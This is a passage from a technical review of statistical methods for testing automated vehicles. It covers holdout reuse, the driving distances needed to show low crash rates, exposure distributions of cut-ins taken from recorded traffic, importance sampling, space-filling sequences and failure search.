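In adaptive reuse, the cycle described earlier, engineers repair a system and rerun the same cases. For example, one of the second tester's 20 draws might expose the flaw, at 36 km/h and a TTC of 1.5 seconds. If the engineers repair the vehicle's response only within 1 km/h and 0.05 seconds of that point, the vehicle will pass all 20 runs when he repeats them, but its failure rate will have fallen only from 5 to about 4.8 per cent. Twenty new draws would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing the remaining flaw.

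The formula for a clean result would give an upper bound of 14 per cent here. The true rate happens to be lower, but the formula no longer applies because the repaired system depends on the test cases. If the engineers could patch every failed case in this way, even a vehicle that fails half of all cut-ins would eventually pass the same 20 cases.

Machine learning has the same problem with the holdout set, the data that developers set aside to measure a trained system's accuracy. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this measurement is valid as long as the system is independent of the holdout data. But developers often check the holdout set several times and use each result to decide what to try next.

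Their demonstration used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of plus or minus one, so no method can predict the labels with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label were large enough and had the same sign in both sets. From these, she selected up to 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and predicted the label by a vote among them. Her predictions scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, although she had used it only to confirm which attributes looked promising, not for training in the usual sense.

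A vehicle manufacturer makes far fewer checks than this analyst, who checked every attribute against the holdout set. But the manufacturer's engineers may see the exact speed and TTC at which the vehicle failed, which reveals more than a correlation. The experiment therefore shows how adaptive reuse can produce a false score, but its figure of 13 percentage points does not indicate the likely size of the effect in vehicle tests.

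Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst submits a system, the algorithm compares the system's results on the training and holdout data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, so the analyst learns little more than that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, it returns no more results. With this procedure, the same analyst received a valid estimate of her classifier's accuracy.

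An authority could use a similar scheme for simulated cut-ins by comparing the manufacturer's pass rate on its own cases with the pass rate on hidden ones. The proven guarantee would require a very large hidden set. For ten checks accurate to five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the constants in the theorem give about four million cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 holdout records, which is still far more cases than a test track could run.

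A simpler result from the same paper depends only on how much information the tester reveals. A yes or no answer is one bit. If the developers have received k bits, the answers can have led them to at most 2^k different versions. The chance of being misled is then at most 2^k times what it would be for a version fixed in advance.

With 90 hidden random cut-ins, a version that was finalised beforehand and has a failure rate of 5 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. If the tester has already rejected two versions and told the manufacturer only that they failed, a third version with the same failure rate has at most a 4 per cent chance of passing. If the tester instead reveals the result of each case after a failed attempt, that one report contains 90 bits, and multiplying the bound by 2^90 makes the guarantee worthless. Limited reuse can therefore be defensible in simulation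 if the cases stay secret. On a track, the vehicle's sensors record the values, so the tester has to draw new ones.

### Rare failures and the number of tests

The bound of about 3/n is useful when the tolerable failure rate is a few per cent, but fatal crashes are far rarer. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The distance is 3 divided by the rate, or 275 million miles, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

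These figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. For an 80 per cent chance, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 vehicles about 500 years.

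*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the 5-billion-mile estimate for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile estimate, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. It also does little to weaken the 5-billion-mile estimate, because that calculation involves about 43 expected deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only above 30.

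Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has now almost reached the smaller distance. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The news article *Data*, on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and died after another car hit him. Whether that is a failure of the automated vehicle depends on the definition, but the human rate used by Kalra and Paddock counts all deaths regardless of fault, so by that measure these miles are not a test with zero failures. With one death counted, the binomial formula requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company does not yet have enough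 miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, and its comparison covers only city streets.

Twenty runs on a test track are a tiny sample by comparison. If all twenty are clean, the upper bound on the probability of a collision in a hard cut-in is still 14 per cent. If a vehicle meets one hard cut-in in every 100 hours of driving, a figure chosen only for illustration, that bound is compatible with one collision about every 720 hours. To support a claim of no more than one such collision in a million hours, the tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, all with the same version of the software. A small track test can expose a common weakness or check whether a simulator gives realistic results, but it cannot establish a very low failure rate on its own.

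Sound evidence from before the test can reduce the number of runs needed. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the 275 million miles with a Bayesian method that makes the most cautious assumption consistent with an assessor's prior beliefs. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. Testers can also save runs through importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and then reweights the results to correct for this, but the correction requires a trustworthy initial distribution.

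## Recorded traffic as the source of ranges and distributions

The second tester draws relative speeds evenly between 10 and 60 km/h, but the relative speeds in real cut-ins are not evenly distributed. Researchers find cut-ins in traffic recordings, describe each one by a few numbers and estimate a probability distribution from them. This exposure distribution shows how often each combination of parameter values occurs in real traffic. Testers can draw test cases from it or use it to set the limits of their ranges.

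### Finding cut-ins in a recording

A traffic recording consists of hours of positions and speeds, with no cut-ins marked. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) finds them by attaching tags such as "changing lane" or "leading vehicle" to each vehicle and then searching for combinations of tags. A cut-in occurs when a vehicle becomes the leading vehicle while changing lane. Three of the cut-ins found were false because the sensors had mismeasured the distance to the lane lines.

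Recordings differ a good deal in size and origin. In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) used a small set, 63 hours from a single car with three radars and a camera. Twenty drivers followed a prescribed route, mostly on motorways, and encountered 289 cut-ins. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan programme.

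*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses an even larger dataset from Mercedes-Benz, with about 18 million cases in which a car ahead brakes. Customers' cars send a report only when their assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the data describe critical braking in detail but do not measure how often it occurs per hour of driving. The data also omit any situation that the assistance systems fail to detect.

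Most recordings show people cutting in ahead of human drivers, who may leave different gaps than an automated vehicle would. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) therefore separates cut-ins ahead of automated vehicles from those ahead of human drivers in 25,906 short recordings by Waymo's vehicles. If drivers cut in differently ahead of automated vehicles, an exposure distribution from ordinary traffic will need correcting once those vehicles are on the road.

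### From recorded cut-ins to new ones

Replaying the 289 cut-ins would test only situations that have already happened. To generate new ones, de Gelder and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. They describe each cut-in in full, with the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments. Adding the duration, the following vehicle's initial speed and the initial distance makes 103 numbers.
2. They rescale the numbers so that a whole series of 50 speeds counts as much as one single value, such as the duration.
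3. They reduce the 103 numbers to a few by singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the patterns in which the cut-ins differ most from one another.
4. They estimate the joint distribution of the remaining numbers by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around every observed cut-in and averages the curves.
5. They pick an observed cut-in at random, shift it by a random amount drawn from its bell curve, and convert the result back into speeds and positions.

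In the third step, the rescaled cut-in i becomes

xᵢ ≈ μ + Σ (from j = 1 to d) σⱼ vᵢⱼ uⱼ

where μ is the average cut-in, uⱼ is the j-th pattern of deviation from it, and σⱼvᵢⱼ is the amount of that pattern in this cut-in. Three patterns account for 84.5 per cent of the variation among the cut-ins, and four for 94.1 per cent. With more patterns, less detail is lost, but the distribution becomes harder to estimate from so few observations.

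The generated cut-ins should resemble real ones without merely copying those in the data. To measure this, de Gelder and colleagues set aside a fifth of the observed cut-ins before they estimate the distribution. They compare sets of cut-ins by the Wasserstein distance. If each set were a pile of earth, this would be the least work it takes to turn one pile into the other. Their scenario representativeness metric is

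M = W(Z, G) + β · [W(Z, G) − W(X, G)]

where X contains the cut-ins behind the estimate, Z the ones set aside and G the generated ones, and W is the distance between two sets. Lower values are better. The second term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows when the generated cut-ins lie closer to X than to Z.

De Gelder and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.25 and tested this choice on artificial data drawn from one estimated distribution, which they treated as the truth. They then compared the metric with the true distance. For cut-ins, the correlation between the two was 0.82 without the penalty and peaked at 0.99 with β near 0.27. They don't yet know why a weight of about this size works.

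The new method used 231 cut-ins for its estimate, with 58 set aside, and generated 10,000. It scored best with three patterns, at 1.30 (lower is better). A conventional description with five fixed parameters scored 1.70. That description assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and moves sideways along a sine curve. The gap was much wider in a second scenario, in which the car ahead brakes, with the new method scoring 0.84 and the fixed parameters 2.65.

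The method generates each new cut-in by slightly altering a recorded one. De Gelder and colleagues warn that it is unlikely to produce a reckless cut-in if the recording contains none.

### When parameters depend on each other

A tester who knows only each parameter's distribution may draw each one separately. Suppose in real traffic, drivers who cut in at a much lower speed than the vehicle behind usually leave a long gap. The table shows 1,000 invented cut-ins, labelled fast if the relative speed is above 30 km/h and short if the gap is below 20 metres.

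| Relative speed | Gap | In traffic | Speed and gap drawn independently | Same number from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Short | 580 | 420 | 250 |
| Slow | Long | 120 | 280 | 250 |
| Fast | Short | 20 | 180 | 250 |
| Fast | Long | 280 | 120 | 250 |

The independent draws match traffic on each parameter separately, since 300 cut-ins are fast and 600 have a short gap in both. But the draws produce nine times as many fast cut-ins at short gaps as occur in traffic, and less than half as many at long gaps.

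Suppose a vehicle collides in one in ten of the fast, short cut-ins and never in the others. It would collide in 0.2 per cent of cut-ins in traffic, but independent draws would give an estimate of 1.8 per cent. Another vehicle might detect distant cars too late and fail in 1 per cent of the fast, long cut-ins. Its true failure rate would be 0.28 per cent, but the estimate would be only 0.12 per cent. The same error can therefore make a vehicle look worse or better than it is. Engineers who tune a vehicle to such a test will also be tuning it to an unrealistic mix of traffic, which may make it brake needlessly in ordinary cut-ins.

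Some parameters of real traffic are correlated, while others are hardly correlated at all. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates a correlation of 0.24 between an intruding car's offset and the depth of its intrusion, but −0.01 between its orientation and the speed of the host vehicle. These figures come from a copula, a function that describes the dependence between parameters separately from their individual distributions. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) fits a copula to traffic data from a roundabout and concludes that testers cannot neglect the correlations.

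A single correlation for each pair of parameters may still be too crude. The widely used Gaussian copula assumes that as one parameter rises, the other tends either to rise throughout or to fall throughout. Reichenbächer and colleagues tested it on 4.1 million cases of a car ahead suddenly slowing down. The approximate Wasserstein distance between generated and real data was 11.8 for the Gaussian copula and 1.65 for a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions. On a second set of 13.6 million cases, the copula did slightly better, at 0.51 against 0.54, although it smoothed over drivers' tendency to keep a shorter time headway at higher speeds.

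The representativeness metric gives less clear evidence about independent draws. For cut-ins, de Gelder and colleagues obtained a score of 1.28 when they treated their three patterns as independent and a marginally worse 1.30 when they included dependence. This is plausible because the decomposition had already removed the linear correlations. But independence also scored slightly better with the five fixed parameters, at 1.67 against 1.70. The metric averages over all cut-ins, so an error in the rare, dangerous combinations barely affects it, whereas a crash rate may depend almost entirely on those combinations.

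### Sampling by exposure and sampling evenly

If testers draw cut-ins as often as they occur in traffic, the share of runs that end in a crash is a direct estimate of the crash rate per cut-in. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) builds its overall crash rate from the same two ingredients. For a list of possible cut-ins x, the rate is

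P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) · p(x)

where p(x) is the exposure frequency. To get a rate per hour, the tester also needs the number of cut-ins per hour. In the same 63 hours of driving, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, counted 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. At that frequency, the first vehicle's rate of 0.2 per cent would mean a collision about every 106 hours.

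Exposure sampling produces mostly easy cases. A hundred draws would include about two fast, short cut-ins and have an 18 per cent chance of producing a collision. If the tester split the hundred draws equally among the four groups, the chance would be about 92 per cent. Uniform sampling has this advantage whenever the dangerous combinations are rare in traffic.

However, 2.5 per cent of those evenly spread runs would end in a collision, which is not an accident rate for any road. A tester who knows the exposure distribution can correct this figure by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. The weight for the fast, short cut-ins is 20/250, which brings 2.5 per cent back to 0.2 per cent. Without the exposure distribution, the result also depends on which variable the tester samples evenly. Drawing the TTC evenly produces a different set of cut-ins from drawing the gap evenly, so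 two testers who both sample "uniformly" can report different failure rates for the same vehicle.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Recorded traffic can also help to set the limits of a range. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, requires that an activated system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It leaves open how rare a cut-in must be before it stops being foreseeable. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose to choose a threshold ε, in cut-ins per hour, and then to set the range so that

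cut-ins per hour × (1 − probability of a cut-in inside the range) = ε

With 4.71 cut-ins per hour and a threshold of 0.1, the range must contain 97.9 per cent of all cut-ins. The limits were calculated in two ways. One uses kernel density estimation for all parameters together. The other uses extreme value theory, which fits a curve only to the tail of one parameter's distribution, in this case the speed ratio (the other car's speed divided by that of the vehicle under test). The last column of the table converts this ratio to a relative speed for a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h.

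| Method | Threshold (per hour) | Shortest gap (m) | Lowest speed ratio | Highest relative speed at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimate | 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.70 | 30 km/h |
| Density estimate | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90 km/h |
| Extreme values | 0.1 | no limit set | 0.81 | 19 km/h |
| Extreme values | 0.01 | no limit set | 0.42 | 58 km/h |

The methods are not strictly comparable, because the extreme-value limit applies the whole threshold to the speed ratio, while the density estimate also excludes very short gaps. With the density estimate, many ranges satisfy the equation, since testers can allow lower speed ratios if they exclude more of the short gaps.

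At a threshold of 0.01, the results also depend heavily on assumptions about the tail. In 63 hours, the expected number of cut-ins outside such a range is 0.63, so the recording may contain none. The extreme-value curve is based on the lowest tenth of the speed ratios, about 30 cut-ins.

De Gelder and Op den Camp contrast their approach with earlier work by Nakamura and colleagues, which keeps a range containing, for example, 99 per cent of the fitted distribution. If a scenario occurs 4.71 times an hour, values outside that range occur about once every 21 hours, often enough to be foreseeable for a fleet of thousands of vehicles.

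The chosen limit determines which flaws a tester can find. For a vehicle at 100 km/h, a flaw that appears at a relative speed of 50 km/h is within the range in only two of the table's four rows. A manufacturer that supplies the recording, the threshold or the estimation method can therefore remove hard cases from the test, just as it can by narrowing the ODD.

### How the choice of parameters changes the result

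A simplified cut-in may produce a different test result from the real one, even with realistic ranges and distributions. The representativeness metric compares movements and does not measure whether the vehicle under test passes or fails. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared test outcomes in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems: How (not) to parameterize scenarios?*

One study used highD, a set of vehicle trajectories filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. From 2,992 cut-ins, the researchers selected 362 in which the other car was clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead. None of these had come close to a collision, so they simulated each at ten headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They compared the resulting 3,620 runs, which used the recorded movements, with runs of the same cut-ins in seven simplified forms. Four models of careful driving took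 the place of the automated system. With the recorded movements, the number of collisions ranged from 266 to 538, depending on the model.

Simplifying a recorded cut-in can turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. De Gelder and Op den Camp combine both errors in the F1 score, which is 1 if the same runs fail with the recorded and the simplified movements. Suppose 100 runs fail with the recorded movements, 150 fail with the simplified ones, and 90 fail with both. The simplified test then reproduces 90 per cent of the real failures (its recall), and 60 per cent of the failures it produces are real (its precision). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.72.

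One simplification makes the other car change lane instantly. This generally produced many false failures, because the automated vehicle had less time to react than in the recording. Another, similar to the one in UN Regulation No. 157, gives the other car a constant forward speed, and adding the car's average acceleration improved agreement with the recordings. Describing the other car's motion with four or five numbers from the singular value decomposition generally gave the best agreement.

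Simplifying a scenario can also make a test too easy. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle. When the lane change was simplified to be instant, the tests missed so many failures for two of the driver models that the F1 score was almost zero. Tests that used the usual simplified descriptions of a braking car also missed many failures.

These results come from simple driver models in simulation, and a complete automated system may be sensitive to other details. De Gelder and Op den Camp conclude that the best choice of parameters depends on the system, the scenario and the pass criterion, and they want the UN regulation to require a justification for that choice. They also see a case for using fewer parameters, even if the F1 score is lower, because each extra parameter makes the distribution harder to estimate and the parameter space harder to cover.

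The other driver's reactions matter as well. In *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025) simulated 435,456 runs at an intersection where another vehicle approaches from the right. They drew parameter values uniformly and tested eight simple systems, including emergency braking, an assistant that speeds up or slows down to avoid a conflict, and a baseline that did not react. The other vehicle either kept a constant speed, adjusted its speed to provoke a collision up to a certain point, or kept adjusting throughout.

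The second behaviour generally caused more crashes than constant speed for systems without emergency braking, but fewer for systems with it. By aiming for a direct collision, the other vehicle made some conflicts easier for emergency braking to prevent. Continuous adjustment generally caused the most crashes, except with the baseline system. Impact speeds did not change in proportion to the number of crashes. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore advise against comparing results from two scenarios without knowing in detail how each was designed. A developer could rank higher just because the test's designers chose a different behaviour for the other vehicle.

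### Parameters that nobody samples

Any description of a cut-in omits some details. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019), for example, describes a cut-in with two parameters, the gap and the relative speed. It assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed after cutting in, and it sets the road in advance. However many combinations a tester samples, none will show how the system handles a car that brakes just after cutting in.

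Sensors add more parameters. In *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios in Simulation-based Safety Validation*, Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021) consider a radar-based emergency brake and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with 21 levels of rain, 9 road widths, 28 vehicle speeds, 13 pedestrian positions along the road and 20 walking speeds. These alone make about 1.4 million combinations. In all of them the pedestrian has the same radar reflectivity, the highest estimate they found in the literature. This value suits their purpose of finding the maximum distance at which the radar could detect a pedestrian. But testing with only this value would leave the brake untested on pedestrians who reflect less.

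| Source | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| *Testing Scenario Library Generation, Part II* | Gap, relative speed | Road, other car's speed after the cut-in |
| Glasmacher and colleagues | Speeds, timing, the other vehicle's reactions | Intersection, path of the other vehicle |
| Elster and colleagues | Rain, road width, speeds, positions | Pedestrian's reflectivity, widths of pavement and crosswalk |

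The sampled test for each item in the last column is still fixed, so a system can overfit to it, just as it can overfit to a dummy on a test track.

Recorded traffic cannot always supply the missing distributions. The highD trajectories show how vehicles moved, but not how they would look to a camera facing a low sun. Testers can still change the dummy, the track or the time of day between assessments. Without exposure data they cannot convert the results into an accident rate, but they may notice that the vehicle's performance depends on a condition they had held constant. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest replaying recorded scenarios alongside the simplified ones, which would restore details of movement that the parameters leave out.

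### Sharing recordings and checking the method

No single recording covers all the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes how authorities and manufacturers could draw on several scenario databases at once. Each database usually covers a limited area and has its own format. A shared interface from the European project SUNRISE lets users search them from one place. A successor project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how representative a selection is and how much of the operational design domain (ODD) it covers. It is also developing tools that document each search so that others can reconstruct it, which would help them detect a selection that omits hard cases.

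Op den Camp and de Gelder want the assessment to end in an estimate of risk. For each scenario, they multiply the exposure, the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the products over the whole ODD. Because this estimate depends on every choice discussed above, they ask manufacturers to document the validation of the scenario database, the estimated distributions, the sampling method, the simulator and the track targets, but they do not specify how to carry out that validation. Their paper sets out a procedure but does not report a trial of it.

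They also expect vehicles in service to meet scenarios that no database contains, for instance because new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads or real conditions differ slightly from the declared ODD. They therefore want monitoring after approval to detect unknown scenarios and unexpected responses by the vehicle. Another European project, CERTAIN, is due to develop methods for this by 2028.

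## Simulation studies comparing ways to choose parameter values

Testers who simulate thousands of cut-ins may want to estimate how often the vehicle would fail in traffic, or to find failures quickly so that engineers can fix them. Studies of sampling often mix these aims, although they call for different designs. Testers estimating a failure rate must know how likely each case was to enter the sample, while those looking for failures can ignore the probabilities and sample cases where the vehicle seems weakest.

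Estimating the failure rate and finding failures conflict most as aims when failures are rare. Exposure sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the rate but produces few failures, while a search finds failures without estimating how often they occur. Importance sampling is a compromise between the two methods.

### How importance sampling works

Besides the exposure distribution p(x), the tester needs a sampling distribution q(x), which gives the probability of drawing each cut-in x. The procedure has four steps:

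1. Choose q so that dangerous cut-ins are more likely than they are in traffic.
2. Draw n cut-ins from q and simulate them.
3. Give each collision the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ (from i = 1 to n) I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 if it does not. A collision in a cut-in that the tester draws 25 times as often as it occurs in traffic counts for only a twenty-fifth.

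In the invented traffic of the previous section, 2 per cent of cut-ins were fast with a short gap. The vehicle collided in one in ten of these and in no others, so its true failure rate was 0.2 per cent. Suppose the tester uses 50 of 100 runs to test fast, short cut-ins. Each collision in those runs has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If five of the 50 runs end in a collision, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04/100, or 0.2 per cent.

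The weighted estimate is more precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.09 percentage points. With 100 draws from the exposure distribution, the standard error would be 0.45 points, more than twice the rate itself, and the tester would need about 2,600 such draws to match the weighted estimate. The tester needs fewer runs with weighting because they know beforehand which parameter values are dangerous.

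In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) automated the choice of the sampling distribution q, which they had previously tuned by hand. They modelled human drivers from recorded traffic and changed the distributions to produce riskier lane changes. They searched for the best q with the cross-entropy method, which draws cases from a first guess at q, keeps those that end in the event of interest, shifts q towards them and repeats. They then used the known probabilities to convert the results into an estimate for real driving.

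Later studies train the surrounding traffic by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Crashes are rare in ordinary simulated traffic, so a program rewarded only for causing them has little to learn from. Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning, which concentrates training on safety-critical moments. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the technique to generate test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures. Estimating a failure rate, rather than only finding failures, also requires the weights.

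Researchers can check an accelerated estimate by comparing it with a much longer series of draws from the exposure distribution in the same simulator. Agreement shows that the weighting works, but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. An error in the exposure distribution also causes an error in the estimate. If fast, short cut-ins made up 4 per cent of real traffic instead of 2, the true failure rate in the example would be twice the estimate.

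### When the estimate is precise but wrong

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate if the tester misjudges which scenarios are dangerous. Suppose the vehicle also detects distant cars too late and collides in 1 per cent of fast cut-ins with a long gap. These make up 28 per cent of traffic, so the true failure rate is 0.48 per cent.

The tester is convinced that only short gaps matter, so 970 of the 1,000 runs are fast cut-ins with a short gap, and each of the other three groups gets ten. About 97 runs end in a collision, nearly all of them in the group the tester expected. The estimated collision rate is about 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.24 per cent, but the true rate is twice the upper end of this interval.

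In about one attempt in ten, at least one of the ten fast, long cut-ins also ends in a collision. One such collision has a weight of 0.28/0.01, or 28, so it raises the estimate from 0.2 to 3 per cent. Over many repetitions the high and low estimates average out to the correct rate, but the tester usually makes only one attempt, which will probably give a low estimate with a narrow interval.

The weights contain a warning. Testers can calculate an effective sample size from the weights w of all runs, including those without a collision:

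effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For these 1,000 runs it is about 23. The sample therefore says little about most of the traffic, however many collisions it contains.

Drawing half the cases from the exposure distribution is a simple precaution, because it keeps every weight from exceeding 2. A thousand runs would then include about 140 fast cut-ins with a long gap, and the chance of at least one collision among them would rise from 10 to 76 per cent. The tester loses some precision if the original guess was right. Weighting cannot account for cut-ins that have zero probability under q.

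The best sampling method also depends on the system and on what the tester knows about it. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling techniques for estimating the accuracy of neural networks in operation. The study addresses the same problem of getting a trustworthy estimate from few tests, though it does not concern driving.

### Grids and space-filling sequences

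A tester who does not know where the failures are may prefer to cover the whole parameter space evenly, for example with a regular grid. According to Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, a grid can overlook scenarios that are more critical than any it contains. They credit Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) with demonstrating this in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, where they evaluated the effect of replacing continuous parameter ranges with separate values.

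Testers can also space the steps according to the exposure distribution, choosing more values in the ranges that are common in traffic. The resulting scenarios are more realistic, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that this is useful only if common scenarios are also the ones relevant to safety. If they are not, the tester may exclude a rare, critical combination before running any tests.

A grid also wastes runs on parameters that don't affect the outcome. Schütt and colleagues varied three parameters at an intersection and found that one of them, a speed, had almost no influence on the outcome. With 15 values for each of three parameters, a grid has 3,375 points. If one parameter has no effect, the grid tests only 225 different cases, 15 times each.

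Halton sequences avoid this repetition. They are space-filling sequences, which place each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. The tester numbers the points, writes each number in base 2, and puts its digits in reverse order after "0.". This gives a fraction between 0 and 1, which sets the point's position on the first axis. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. For the second axis, the tester does the same in base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. Each further axis uses the next prime number as its base.

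For the cut-in, the first four relative speeds would be 35, 22.5, 47.5 and 16.25 km/h. The first point combines 35 km/h with a time to collision of about 1.7 seconds, a third of the way from the EU boundary to 3 seconds. This point happens to lie inside the flaw around 35 km/h that the six fixed tests missed.

However, the standard Halton sequence is a fixed test set. A manufacturer that knows the axes and ranges can calculate every test case in advance and correct the vehicle's behaviour at exactly those points. The tester can prevent this by shifting all the points by a random amount after the manufacturer freezes the system. Points that leave one side of the space re-enter on the other, so the set remains evenly spread, but nobody can predict it.

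Covering the parameter space evenly also gets harder with more parameters. The seventh and eighth axes of a Halton sequence use the bases 17 and 19, and on these two axes the first 16 points lie on a straight line. A tester with few runs would therefore leave most combinations of those two parameters untested.

### Combinatorial testing with sampled values

Some parameters, such as the type of vehicle cutting in, have no values in between. Combinatorial testing handles these by covering every combination of a few parameters at a time, instead of every combination of all of them. Four parameters with three values each have 81 complete combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. Those nine tests have only a one in three chance of finding a flaw that requires particular values of three parameters, because they include nine of the 27 possible combinations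 for those parameters.

Continuous parameters such as speed fit less easily into this scheme, so testers usually divide them into equivalence classes, and an expert picks one value for each class. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) argue that the right speed classes for a straight road may be wrong for a sharp turn. They propose semi-concrete scenarios, in which a combinatorial algorithm sets the discrete parameters and the continuous ones keep their ranges. The tester then samples values from those ranges.

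They tried this on an adaptive cruise control in the simulator CarMaker. Their model of possible scenarios had 31 parameters, with each continuous range divided into three parts. They created 50 faulty versions of the cruise control by inserting random faults, then counted how many versions each set of tests detected. They repeated the random sampling ten times. The table compares the results of random sampling with those of the expert values.

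| Combinations covered | Choice of continuous values | Scenarios | Faults detected, compared with expert values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | Expert values | 7 | – |
| Single values | Random, from the whole range | 5 | More, large effect (p = 0.042) |
| Single values | Random, from each part of the range | 7 | More, medium effect (p = 0.069) |
| Pairs | Expert values | 80 | – |
| Pairs | Random, from the whole range | 30 | About the same (p = 1.0) |
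| Pairs | Random, from each part of the range | 80 | More, large effect (p < 0.005) |

The two sets of 80 scenarios give the clearest comparison because they cover the same parts of each range and differ only in whether the values within those parts are fixed or random. The set with random values detected more faults. Whole-range sampling did about as well with 30 scenarios as the expert values did with 80.

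The experiment used random faults in one assistance function, and no engineer had tuned the faulty versions to the expert values. It therefore measures how well sampling finds accidental faults. A system tuned to the 80 fixed scenarios could pass all of them and still fail at nearby parameter values. Random values might have a larger advantage in testing such a system, but the experiment did not include one.

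Birkemeyer and colleagues also added a simple form of feedback, redrawing the values up to 50 times if no object came into the sensor's view within the first ten seconds. This clearly helped the smallest sets, with five scenarios drawn from whole ranges, but made little difference to the larger ones. It increased simulation effort by a median of 1.2 per cent for whole ranges and 14 per cent for divided ones. Because redrawing removes uneventful cases, a tester who wanted a failure rate would have to account for them.

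### Searching for failures

A search uses much more feedback, since every result influences the choice of the next case. It therefore needs a measure of how close the vehicle came to failing. Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, compared such a search with a Halton sequence. They simulated a car ahead braking suddenly on a motorway, and tested a simple emergency braking function that activates when the distance to that car falls below a set value.

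The search algorithm, GLIS, first tests some random points, then fits a smooth surface that predicts the safety margin across the parameter space. It chooses each new point to balance a small predicted margin with distance from earlier tests, and it refits the surface after every run.

In 70 runs each, the Halton sequence found two violations and GLIS found eleven. A violation meant that the vehicle came closer to the car ahead than a safety formula allows and did not brake adequately, not necessarily that it crashed.

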